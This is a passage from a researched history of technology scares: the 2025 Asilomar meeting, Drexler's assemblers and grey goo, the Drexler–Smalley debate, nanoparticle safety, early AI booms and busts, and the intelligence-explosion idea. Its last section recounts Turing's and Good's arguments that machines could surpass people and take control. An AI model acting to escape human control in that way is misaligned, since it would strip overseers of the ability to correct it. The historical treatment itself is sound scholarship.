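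For the fiftieth anniversary, in February 2025, about 300 people returned to the same conference centre, including biologists, ethicists, lawyers, officials and people from industry. The organisers put biological weapons on the programme, along with AI, synthetic cells and the release of engineered organisms. One of the most urgent topics was mirror life, meaning bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules that all known organisms use. Two months earlier, a group of scientists had warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and had argued that nobody should make them. As in 1974, the people giving the warning knew the field well, some had hoped to do the work themselves, and the organisms did not yet exist. This time the participants wrote separate appeals, and each person could choose which to sign, instead of trying to agree on one statement.

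## Nanotechnology: from grey goo to nanoparticle safety, 1986 to 2008

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, the width of a few atoms. Nanotechnology now covers almost any work that controls matter at scales of 1 to 100 nanometres, including the making of some sun creams and stain-resistant trousers. K. Eric Drexler made the word famous in a far more ambitious sense. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) Drexler, then a research affiliate of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, described molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves.

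The biologists who paused their work in 1974 could already make the organisms they feared, but nobody knew how to build Drexler's machines. Hopes for them still helped to launch a research programme worth billions of dollars, and by 2003 some of the programme's leading supporters were insisting that the machines were impossible.

### What Drexler imagined

Drexler's basic machine was the molecular assembler, a box about a million atoms in size with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. A conveyor supplies molecules, and a tape reader turns the bumps on a molecular tape into movements of the arm. The arm presses each reactive molecule against the object under construction, where a chemical reaction bonds it. Drexler's best evidence that such machines could work was that cells already contain ribosomes, which build proteins one piece at a time by following instructions copied from DNA.

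Drexler thought assemblers would bring cheap goods without pollution, near-immortality and the settlement of the solar system. He described a rocket engine that would grow in a vat of milky fluid in less than a day, almost without human attention, and have less than a tenth of the mass of a metal one. A single assembler would take far too long to make anything that large, so the plan needed enormous numbers of them, and the practical way to get them was to have assemblers build more assemblers.

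Drexler also saw danger in replicators, machines that can copy themselves. He imagined artificial "bacteria" that could eat anything, spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. Enthusiasts called this the "gray goo problem". It takes up only a small part of his chapter on dangers. He wrote more about governments, which might use replicators as programmable germs or find that they no longer needed their citizens as workers. He also warned that both replicators and advanced AI could outcompete human beings.

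### The arithmetic of grey goo

Drexler estimated that a complete self-copying machine, with several arms, a tape reader and a simple computer, would need fewer than 150 million atoms, which he rounded up to a billion to be safe. He assumed it would place a million atoms a second, because the fastest enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, handle almost that many molecules a second. At that rate, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

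The machine and all its copies each make a new copy every 1,000 seconds, so the population doubles at that interval. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 doublings, so one machine becomes 2^36, or about 69 billion. If only the original made copies, it would make 36 in the same time.

They would weigh very little. If the average atom in the machine weighs as much as a carbon atom, all 69 billion come to less than one and a half milligrams. The frightening numbers arrive over the next day or so, as the same assumption shows:

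| Time | Doublings | Combined mass of the machines |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | About 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours | 66 | More than a tonne |
| 29 hours | 106 | More than all the carbon in living things |
| 38 hours | 138 | More than the Earth |

Drexler knew that the last row could not happen, and wrote that the bottle of chemicals feeding the machines would have run dry long before. Later writers often leave out this caveat. Freitas and Merkle end their quotation before it in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), as do the science-policy scholars Arie Rip and Marloes van Amerom in their history of the affair, a chapter of *Governing Future Technologies* (Kaiser, Kurath and colleagues, 2010).

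Robert Freitas, a researcher at the Texas company Zyvex, calculated the other limits, starting with raw materials, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000). "Ecophagy" means eating the environment. Drexler's machines would consist largely of diamond-like carbon, and carbon makes up about 23% of the weight of living matter, so the goo could never weigh more than about a quarter of what it ate. Other elements would run short sooner. The published designs contained 4 to 8% sulphur, but living things contain only about 0.2%, so a replicator short of sulphur might take up to 41 times as long to copy itself, though a better design might need less sulphur.

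By Freitas's estimate, machines drifting on the wind from one starting point would also need nearly a month to cover the planet, but an attacker who released them at a million sites could cut that to 40 minutes. Energy would be a harder limit to overcome. Ordinary rock contains almost none that a tiny machine could use, so the goo would have to get its fuel as well as its carbon from living things. Diamond stores several times as much energy as the same volume of wood or protein, so the goo might run out of energy before it ran out of carbon.

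Heat sets the tightest limit on how fast grey goo could spread. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that making a kilogram of such machinery would release about 100 megajoules, roughly the energy in five kilograms of dry wood. Half of all the copies come from the final doubling, so about half the heat does too. If that doubling took 1,000 seconds, the Earth's surface would reach about 2,000 kelvin (1,700°C), and living matter would burn before the machines could consume it. Keeping the surface below the boiling point of water would stretch the last doubling to about twelve days. If the goo warmed the planet by only 4°C, it would take about 20 months to consume all living matter. Freitas concluded that people would have time to detect the goo and fight back if they were monitoring for it.

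Freitas wanted molecular manufacturing to succeed, so he had a reason to like this answer. It also depends on the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler thought that a very refined process might release a thousandth as much energy, in which case the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling water, although Freitas knew of no design that came close. In an online reply, Peter McCluskey pointed out that the goo could do enormous damage without converting everything, just by cutting living things into pieces. The physical limits would stretch the catastrophe from two days to weeks or months, but they don't rule it out.

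### A national programme and a scare

In 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinated research across the federal government. Its launch document was called *Shaping the World Atom by Atom*, and supporters in government and industry forecast a trillion-dollar market within ten years. Annual federal spending on nanotechnology rose from just under $500 million in 2001 to about $1.5 billion in 2008. Other governments, afraid of falling behind, started their own programmes.

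Most of the money went to people who had no interest in assemblers. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield who advised a British funding agency, describes this in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (Jones, 2011). He argues that politics and culture imposed nanotechnology on scientists more than scientists created it. Chemists who studied fine powders and physicists who studied semiconductors had worked at this scale for years, and now had a reason to adopt the new name. Fields with few results gained credibility from sharing a label with fields that already sold products, which gained some glamour in return. The New Atlantis (2004), an American magazine, argued that lawmakers still thought they were paying for Drexler's version.

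In April 2000, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the future doesn't need us" in *Wired*. Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in that their products might copy themselves and a small group could make them without rare materials or large factories. He believed in the power of these technologies as strongly as their promoters did, and he wanted scientists to give up some lines of research. According to Rip and Van Amerom, newspapers around the world began to use grey goo as an image of nanotechnology's dangers after his essay.

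Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a predatory swarm that escapes from a laboratory, appeared in November 2002. The German nanoscientist Wolfgang Heckl worried that frightened readers would call their senators. "Nanoscience is just in its infancy", he told a newspaper. "We can't afford to be cut off." Drexler's allies were nervous too. Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which wanted governments to prepare for molecular manufacturing, wrote a review explaining why the science in the novel was wrong.

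In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organisation, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials until people knew more about their effects on health and the environment. The group had no standing among scientists, unlike Paul Berg's committee in 1974, and production continued. On 27 April, the *Mail on Sunday* reported that Prince Charles feared grey goo. Harry Kroto, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, accused the prince of "a complete disconnection from reality". The science minister, Lord Sainsbury, publicly denied that grey goo was feasible.

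It is unclear whether many ordinary people were frightened. Rip and Van Amerom found signs that nanotechnology's promoters were more worried about public fear of grey goo than the public was about grey goo itself. In 2004 the ETC Group searched the internet for mentions of the threat and found that most came from promoters and scientists who were worried about public misunderstanding. That result suited the group, whose opponents accused it of spreading the scare. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University in Texas, offered contrary evidence. He read 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren on why they were "nanogeeks", and nearly half assumed that self-copying robots were possible. Most of the children were deeply worried. But these were the best essays from a competition for enthusiasts, so they are weak evidence of what everyone else thought.

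The story ended quickly. In June 2004, Phoenix and Drexler argued in a paper that molecular manufacturing did not need free-roaming, self-copying machines. They thought military misuse was a more urgent danger. Newspapers reported that Drexler had abandoned his own prophecy, and his opponents said he had finally admitted it was a fantasy. In July the ETC Group denied ever talking about grey goo, although it had listed it among its concerns the year before. Prince Charles denied ever believing in it. In the same month, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published a report that the government had commissioned after the prince's intervention. The two academies judged that grey goo was not worth researching.

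Phoenix and Drexler made the technical argument that a factory fixed to a desk could do the same job as loose replicators. But no experiment in those two months had settled the matter, and Freitas's figures on heat had been available for four years. The people who dropped the subject had mostly stopped finding it useful. Campaigners had used it to draw attention to other risks, which by the summer of 2004 could get attention without it.

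### Drexler against Smalley

Smalley had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize with Kroto. He had read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and said it started his interest in nanotechnology. By the end of the decade he was directing a new $33 million centre for nanoscale research at Rice, as MIT Technology Review reported, and arguing for a national programme.

Smalley's objections were mild at first. In an online post of December 1997, Forrest Bishop quoted him as saying that Drexler's idea of a robot assembler "almost certainly will work" at scales above one nanometre, but that the chemistry inside a smaller space was subtler than people realised. In September 2001, after the Initiative began and Joy's essay appeared, Smalley wrote in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American, that self-copying mechanical nanobots were simply not possible. Drexler answered with an open letter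 in 2003. *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed it on 1 December with three further letters in the feature *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced by its deputy editor-in-chief, Baum (2003).

Smalley called his first objection the "fat fingers" problem. A chemical reaction takes place in a space about a nanometre across, and its result depends on where each nearby atom goes. To control all of those atoms, a robot would need many fingers in that space, and they would not fit because they are made of atoms too. His second objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that a finger that holds an atom firmly enough to carry it might not release it in the right place.

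Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would carry whole reactive molecules to the right spot, and the atoms in each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours, so nothing would need to hold them individually. Enzymes and ribosomes already work without such fingers. He accused Smalley of attacking a straw man, and suggested that critics who did this had probably found no flaw in his actual proposal.

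Drexler was right about his technical papers but less accurate about his famous 1986 book. In it he wrote of machines "able to grasp and position individual atoms" and said the assembler would work "atom by atom (or group by group)". The book also described the free-floating replicators that he now disowned. Smalley was answering an earlier version of the idea, which Drexler had popularized and then improved.

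Smalley agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry, but he took the comparison literally and asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would replace damaged ones. He argued that enzymes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could make only things that survive in water. Living things produce wood, flesh and bone, but not silicon crystals, steel or copper. Smalley asked Drexler to describe any way he had of doing equally precise chemistry without water, something chemists had been seeking for centuries.

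Drexler then described a desktop-sized factory that would use computers, conveyors and positioning devices instead of enzymes or roaming robots. Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and rely on random collisions. In his "machine-phase" chemistry, conveyors would bring the molecules together at a chosen angle and keep them away from anything else they might react with. He claimed that, with well-chosen molecules, each step could be as reliable as a switch in a computer. He referred readers to his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) and asked for an independent scientific review.

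Smalley made his best argument in his last letter. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one. To get the right one, many atoms must move at once along a particular path through a space of many dimensions, and a robot arm controls only a few of those dimensions. He compared it to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. Something has to surround and guide the molecules, and he thought it would have to resemble an enzyme and would need a liquid. He suspected that the list of reactions that could work without one was "very, very short". He ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

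Drexler and Smalley came to agree that fingers cannot place single atoms, though Drexler thought this irrelevant. Smalley was wrong that enzymes need water. In the Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, Drexler's supporters cited 1984 work showing that enzymes can operate in other solvents, and noted that some even act on vapours. This undermines Smalley's claim that enzyme-like tools could make little beyond the materials of living things, but it doesn't show that a robot arm could make the long list of materials Drexler wanted. Drexler's colleague Ralph Merkle had calculated in detail how a tool could add carbon to a diamond surface, but a calculation for one reaction falls far short of showing that a factory would work. Smalley also claimed that Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy amounted to agreement, which does not follow.

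Smalley had used both finger problems to argue against self-copying robots, but Freitas and Merkle add that the problems concern whether machines can do precise chemistry, not whether they can copy themselves. If Smalley was right, goo made of diamond-like machines was impossible, but so were the rocket engines. His argument did not rule out scientists making a dangerous replicator another way, for example by altering bacteria.

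Government officials, business groups and many scientists treated the exchange as a victory for Smalley. The magazine's readers may have been less sure. Foresight Institute's *Letters about Drexler/Smalley debate* reports Merkle's count of the eight letters the magazine later printed, in which five supported molecular manufacturing, two seemed sceptical and one was clearly opposed. These letters are too few to show what chemists in general thought.

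Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, interpret the debate as boundary work, an effort to settle who counted as a real scientist in the field. Each man was trying to define nanotechnology, and the definition affected funding and laws. Kaplan and Radin also examine the role of the magazine, which they call "para-scientific" because such publications draw authority from scientific journals but also seek readers outside them. They argue that its editors reduced a complicated set of uncertainties to two opposed positions, which attracted an audience and influenced policy. The letters fit this reading. The men could have argued about which reactions might work, how reliably and at what cost, but the feature's introduction framed the debate as a yes-or-no question of whether assemblers were "physically possible".

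The exchange came too late to affect the most important vote on the subject. The House version of a nanotechnology bill that Congress was writing that autumn ordered a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible and, if so, how soon it might arrive. In October and November, after protests from nanoscientists and probably some lobbying by business, negotiators replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", a process chemists already used. Mark Modzelewski of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, said there had been no interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". The letters appeared in December and gave people a way to justify the decision after it had been made.

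### How the worry moved to particles

As fear of grey goo faded, concern about the safety of nanoparticles became respectable. Nanotechnology's useful products depend on materials behaving differently in very small pieces, so a substance that is safe in bulk may be harmful as a fine powder. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), Jones gave the example of asbestos, a mineral that can be harmless when its atoms form flat sheets and deadly when the sheets roll up into tiny tubes. Carbon nanotubes are rolled-up sheets of graphite. Jones thought this justified handling them with care, but not banning all nanoparticles, since milk contains them too.

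Rip and Van Amerom trace how concern about nanoparticle safety gained acceptance. In March 2002, scientists at a new centre at Rice told the US Environmental Protection Agency that manufactured nanomaterials might accumulate in the body. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, raised general concerns the same year and got almost no response. In July 2003, a study commissioned by Greenpeace in Britain recommended more research. Modzelewski called the study "industrial terrorism", although its author had not asked for a moratorium.

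Attitudes changed in 2004. The toxicologist Eva Oberdörster presented early results on nanoparticles, which drew wide coverage and some criticism of her methods. In May another reinsurer, Swiss Re, compared nanotubes with asbestos, which had cost insurers heavily. In July the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering advised caution about releasing nanoparticles into the environment, because too little was known about their effects. By October, Rice had set up a council on nanoparticle safety that included the NanoBusiness Alliance and environmental groups. Sherwood Boehlert, the congressman who chaired the House science committee, had dismissed Greenpeace's report as the work of extremists, but in 2005 he called for more money for risk research.

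New evidence contributed to this change but was too limited to explain all of it. Swiss Re's report was similar to one from Munich Re that had drawn little attention two years earlier. Rip and Van Amerom think Swiss Re's report fared better because regulators, scientists and companies were ready to discuss the problem by 2004. Companies also had commercial reasons. They had watched the European public reject genetically modified crops and did not want the same to happen to nanotechnology. Fear of particles was also easier for them to manage than fear of goo, because toxicologists can test a particle, regulators can set a limit, and production can continue.

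The fear of grey goo had little basis, but it may have helped bring about useful work on the more ordinary danger of nanoparticles. The prince's intervention contributed to the government's decision to commission the report that put particles at the centre of the debate. Risk research remained a small percentage of nanotechnology budgets, however, and much of the early regulation was voluntary, including the scheme Britain's environment department launched in 2006 for companies to report the nanomaterials they used. In April of that year some users of a German bathroom cleaner called Magic Nano fell ill. The industry was relieved to learn that the aerosol was to blame and that the product may not have contained any nanomaterial.

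The agreement on particles also narrowed the discussion to health and safety. Earlier workshops had covered military uses and the gap between rich and poor countries. Greenpeace and others complained that nobody was asking what the technology was for. The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference had similarly limited their discussion to laboratory safety.

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at Darmstadt, thought that discussions of nanotechnology had the opposite fault and spent too much effort on the distant future. *If and Then* (2007) examines a form of argument he kept meeting, which says that *if* a certain technology became possible, it would have serious consequences, and *then* that society must start dealing with them now. The argument begins with a mere possibility and ends by treating it as something on its way. Nordmann objected that this lets imaginary problems displace present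 ones, and that ethical attention is too scarce to waste. He was thinking especially of writing about human enhancement, but his objection applies equally to grey goo.

Nordmann's objection is strongest when the "if" is unlikely and the response is expensive. It is weaker when waiting would make a problem much harder to solve. Drexler had argued that companies and states would design products for assemblers years before anyone could build an assembler, so the effects of the breakthrough would arrive too fast for slow deliberation. The Asilomar conference's neglect of biological weapons, which had also seemed distant, is another reason to doubt the objection. Nordmann's argument can help readers check whether a writer has dropped the "if", but it can't help them estimate how probable the "if" is.

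### Did the scare harm Drexler's field?

Drexler said that scientists had been happy to call their work nanotechnology while the word was fashionable, then discovered that it came with frightening stories and wanted to be rid of them. Foresight Institute, which he had co-founded, argued more directly that Smalley had attacked molecular manufacturing to protect government support for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which paid for his own research. It said that, of the billions of dollars the government had spent, the amount given directly to molecular manufacturing was "nil".

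Part of this is well supported. Smalley wrote that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not frighten people away from nanotechnology, and Modzelewski accused Drexler of endangering the whole field. But the scare can't have created Smalley's doubts, because he already held them in 1997. *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, published in the Los Angeles Times that November, includes an interview, almost certainly with Smalley, that mentions fat and sticky fingers. The scare better explains why he went from describing a subtle difficulty to saying flatly "never".

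Jones gave a reason for the lack of funding that was unrelated to fear. He thought Drexler's design was a poor bet. Very small objects move through water as if it were treacle, passing molecules shake them constantly, and their surfaces stick to whatever they touch. Over billions of years, living cells have evolved to use the shaking to bring parts together and the stickiness to hold them, while rigid gears and bearings would have to overcome both. Jones did not think Drexler's approach broke any physical law, but among the routes to advanced nanomachines he judged it "the least likely to deliver results". He also thought goo would have to be better adapted to the Earth than life is, and he doubted that engineers could manage this.

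Jones's case is stronger against grey goo than against Drexler's later factory. He says the difficulties apply at ordinary temperatures in water, where a free-roaming replicator would have to operate. The factory would keep its parts dry and sealed, and Drexler proposed using stiff materials and spare capacity to deal with shaking. Jones still expected trouble with friction and precision. He also favoured a rival approach based on soft, lifelike materials, and MacKenzie's certainty trough predicts that people who favour a rival approach will be among the most doubtful. His preference is a reason to check his argument, but it doesn't make him wrong.

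Drexler and Jones also disagreed about how carefully anyone had checked the design. Drexler said *Nanosystems* had withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny, but Jones wrote in 2011 that scientists had largely left its details unexamined. If Jones is right, neither the book's survival nor scientists' rejection of it proves much about the design. He also points out that *Engines of Creation* contained few details on which a laboratory could base a research programme. That would have made it hard to propose experiments to a funding agency.

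So the lack of a large programme is weak evidence of distortion. An official who had ignored the scare and read only Jones might have refused the money too. Dropping the feasibility study is harder to defend, because the study would have cost little and the uncertainty that made a large programme unwise was the best reason to order one. The harm was limited, because a National Research Council committee examined molecular manufacturing anyway in a 2006 review. *A Matter of Size* concluded that nobody could yet predict reliably how well such systems would work, and suggested funding experiments to test the theory. This verdict was more cautious than Smalley's or Drexler's, and a feasibility study could have given it to Congress sooner.

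The effect of the exclusion is also hard to judge. Foresight complained that funding never arrived, not that existing funding was withdrawn, and nobody knows what a funded programme would have produced. Related work went ahead under other names. By 2007 researchers were building molecular motors and describing them as steps towards future nanomachines, and a British research council had awarded £2.5 million to a project to build materials molecule by molecule. One of the scientists involved credited Drexler, and the journalist reporting this had to explain Drexler's ideas to readers.

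Grey goo had almost vanished from serious discussion by the end of 2004, but the stigma remained. Drexler was still an outsider in the field he had made famous, and Rip and Van Amerom doubted in 2010 that newer research would rehabilitate him. By 2015, when he spoke to Open Philanthropy (2015), an American grant-maker, his goal had a new name, "atomically precise manufacturing", and "nanotechnology" often meant kinds of materials science that had little to do with it.

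## Artificial intelligence before ChatGPT: booms, cutbacks and the first extinction warnings, 1956 to 2022

Scientists stopped taking Drexler's assemblers seriously before anyone had tried to build one. AI researchers, by contrast, built machines, showed them to reporters, and more than once lost their funding when the machines did less than people had expected. Until about 2014, funders and officials moved mostly between hope and disappointment. A few people were already predicting catastrophe, but they had little effect on budgets.

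The field took its name from a 1955 proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College, which met the next summer with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and the other organisers thought that ten scientists could make a significant advance in two months. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped to write one of the first reasoning programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997.

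Simon went further in 1960, forecasting that machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations in "much less than 25 years". The historian Thomas Haigh quotes the forecast in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). Simon expected fewer people to work as scientists and executives, and more as "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers". He described this as a change in the labour market and did not suggest that the machines might be dangerous.

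Haigh gives a practical reason for such confidence. Early AI needed expensive computers and had almost nothing to sell, so its leaders had to persuade a few rich sponsors that success was near. The most important sponsor was the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which supplied about 75% of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964. ARPA gave money to a few well-connected laboratories and did not ask for specific results, so the promise-requirement cycle was slow to affect them.

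### The perceptron

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research held a press conference in Washington to present the perceptron, a learning machine designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. A perceptron multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. After a wrong answer, it shifts its weights slightly towards values that would give the right answer. Rosenblatt argued, correctly, that if any set of weights solves a task, this procedure will find one.

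Frank Rosenblatt's team simulated his perceptron on an IBM computer and showed it squares on the left or right of a field. It identified the side correctly in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected later versions to walk, talk, reproduce and be conscious of their existence. A Tulsa newspaper ran the headline "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks", an early sign that one demonstration could feed both hope and dread. Olazaran (1991) points out in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that the machine could not have told a square from a triangle of about the same size, because it compared how much the images overlapped and ignored their shape.

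Minsky, who had known Rosenblatt at school, thought the approach was a dead end. He and the mathematician Seymour Papert spent several years on a book, *Perceptrons* (1969), about what such machines could not do. A simple example is a perceptron that must answer "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*:

| First input | Second input | Correct answer | Condition |
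|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | No | 0 ≤ *t* |
| On | Off | Yes | *a* > *t* |
| Off | On | Yes | *b* > *t* |
| On | On | No | *a* + *b* ≤ *t* |

The middle rows together require *a* + *b* to be more than 2*t*. Since *t* cannot be negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* must be above the threshold. But the last row requires *a* + *b* not to exceed the threshold. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any.

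Adding another layer of units between the inputs and the answer solves the problem, but nobody in the 1960s had a good method for training several layers. Minsky and Papert proved nothing general about such networks, and offered only an "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron this way would be "sterile".

Most of the money for research on neural networks, as people now call machines of this kind, had gone before the book came out, according to Olazaran, who interviewed many of those involved. The popular story is that the book killed the research. A group at the Stanford Research Institute stopped its work on neural networks when funding ran out in 1966. Marvin Denicoff, an official at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that his office could offer $40,000 to $50,000 while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or millions, and that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money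 well before the book. A colleague at Cornell remembered much larger grants, which disappeared after Congress told the Pentagon to fund only research with a direct military use. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and Rosenblatt, who died in a boating accident in 1971, left no public account of his own.

Minsky and Papert also wrote the book partly because of competition for money. Minsky said they acted because the perceptron researchers were asking for bigger machines, and Papert later admitted to "some hostility". Olazaran concludes that their side won because it had stronger allies, above all ARPA and the digital computer, and not because its arguments were inherently better. This is convincing for networks with several layers, about which Minsky and Papert had only a hunch. It is less convincing for the decision not to build a giant perceptron, since even Marshall Yovits, who had funded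 Rosenblatt, thought such a machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time.

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years, and that it would then educate itself until its powers were "incalculable". Minsky denied saying this. Charles Rosen, whose robot was the subject of the article, thought much of the article was rubbish but enjoyed the notoriety.

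### Two official verdicts

Machine translation was the first part of AI to lose its funding because of an official report. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated about 60 carefully chosen Russian sentences, and one of the project's leaders suggested that computer translation might be a reality within five years. American agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation over the next decade, then asked a committee known as ALPAC to assess the results. It reported in 1966 that human translators were better and cheaper, that there was no shortage of them, and that there was no foreseeable prospect of useful machine translation. The committee recommended support for the study of language by computer, but American funding for machine translation largely ended.

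Unlike most judges of a young technology, ALPAC could compare the machine's work with that of people who already did the job. Britain's Science Research Council later asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who studied fluids, to review the whole of AI, a much broader subject. His survey appeared with several replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

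Lighthill approved of work on automation and of computer models of the brain, although both had disappointed him. He was much harsher about general-purpose robots, which were supposed to link the two. Without that link, he saw no good reason to treat AI as one field. He blamed many of the failures on the combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. If a program has ten options at each step, it must consider ten billion sequences to look ten steps ahead. A computer a hundred times faster can look only two steps further. This objection was sound, and mathematicians were finding at about the same time that many of AI's standard problems grow this way.

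As late as 1972, some scientists wrote to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He took these claims as a reason to check past predictions against results.

The report's origin was less neutral than its argument. According to an introduction to the online edition, the Council wanted an unbiased view when researchers at Edinburgh were pressing it to buy an expensive American computer. Haigh says the Council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory there. Lighthill admitted that he was a layman who had spent two months on the subject, and McCarthy complained in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that he cited no specific papers. Britain's academic leaders lost confidence in AI and did not regain it for almost ten years. If Haigh is right about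 the Council's motive, that helps explain why the Council accepted the report so readily.

Many histories describe the years from 1974 to 1980 as the first "AI winter". Haigh disputes this, noting that membership of the main American association for AI researchers grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership is an imperfect measure, because people can join a society without having a grant, but the growth suggests that the cuts hurt a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the histories, more than they hurt the field.

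Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the metaphor of an AI "winter" because it implies that the cycle will repeat like the seasons, when AI is a bundle of techniques, some of which keep improving while others are out of favour. Gartner's curve has the same fault. AI is especially prone to this confusion because of its name. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski (2024), in *Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that people tend to associate each specialised program with the vision of a general intelligence. This lets researchers claim too much for a narrow success and critics conclude too much from a narrow failure.

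### Expert systems and the real winter

The next boom came from a more modest idea, the expert system, a program that imitated a specialist by following rules, usually a few hundred of them. An engineer interviewed the specialist, wrote down rules of the form "if this, then that", ran them on test cases, traced each mistake to a rule and asked the specialist to correct it. The computer maker DEC used a system called XCON, which started with 480 rules, to work out which parts each customer's order required. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

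Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the best-known advocate of expert systems, co-founded three companies. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Haigh, Communications of the ACM) describes his campaign to persuade Americans that Japan's government-backed Fifth Generation computer project would overtake them. The campaign worked, and in 1983 ARPA, by then called DARPA, began a Strategic Computing programme, promising Congress self-driving military vehicles. The programme spent about $1 billion over ten years. Britain responded to Japan with its own programme, Alvey, which restored funding to the kind of research that had suffered after Lighthill's report.

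Some researchers expected trouble. At the 1984 meeting of the American AI association, which was starting to resemble a trade fair, Drew McDermott of Yale chaired a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI". He described a worst case in which autonomous vehicles failed, Japan gave up, the start-ups collapsed and researchers renamed their projects to escape the stigma. Some people called such a collapse an "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists thought might follow an atomic war. As MacKenzie's certainty trough predicts, the people nearest the work were more doubtful than the companies rushing to hire them.

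Much of McDermott's worst case came true. DARPA dropped its land vehicle at the end of 1987, after disappointing progress and budget cuts. Companies found that software meant to replace experts needed new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its own systems, and few other firms could afford that. Haigh reports that by 2010 English-language books mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak. Researchers who still worked on neural networks called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition.

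Most of the evidence against expert systems came from commercial experience. Investors had learned what the programs cost to run, rather than anything new about intelligence, and nobody could have known those costs for certain in 1983. The fear of Japan is easier to criticise, because Feigenbaum stood to gain from it and the Fifth Generation project fell well short of its goals.

### The intelligence explosion

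The idea that AI might escape human control is nearly as old as the field. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing, a British mathematician and founder of computer science, said that machines would probably surpass human abilities and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, explained how this could happen.

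Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, so long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

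Whether an explosion follows depends on how quickly the design work gets harder, although Good wrote as if one were certain. Suppose a machine takes two years to design a successor that works twice as fast. If each new design is no harder than the last, the successor takes one year for the next step, its own successor takes six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four, so in theory an unlimited number of generations fits into four years. But if each new design is twice as hard as the last, every step takes two years and progress stays steady.

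Good's paper expressed both hope and fear. It begins by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. According to the writer James Barrat, Good suspected late in life that "survival" should have been "extinction". Lighthill consulted Good for the 1973 report, but the danger does not seem to have interested officials, who were worried that AI would achieve too little.

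Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, took up the argument at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He named this moment the technological singularity, listed human extinction among the possible outcomes, and hoped that enhancing human minds might be safer. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected much the same event and welcomed it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity in 2045, with very long lives for those who reached it. He also discussed the dangers at length, and a conversation with him had led Bill Joy to write his alarmed essay of 2000.

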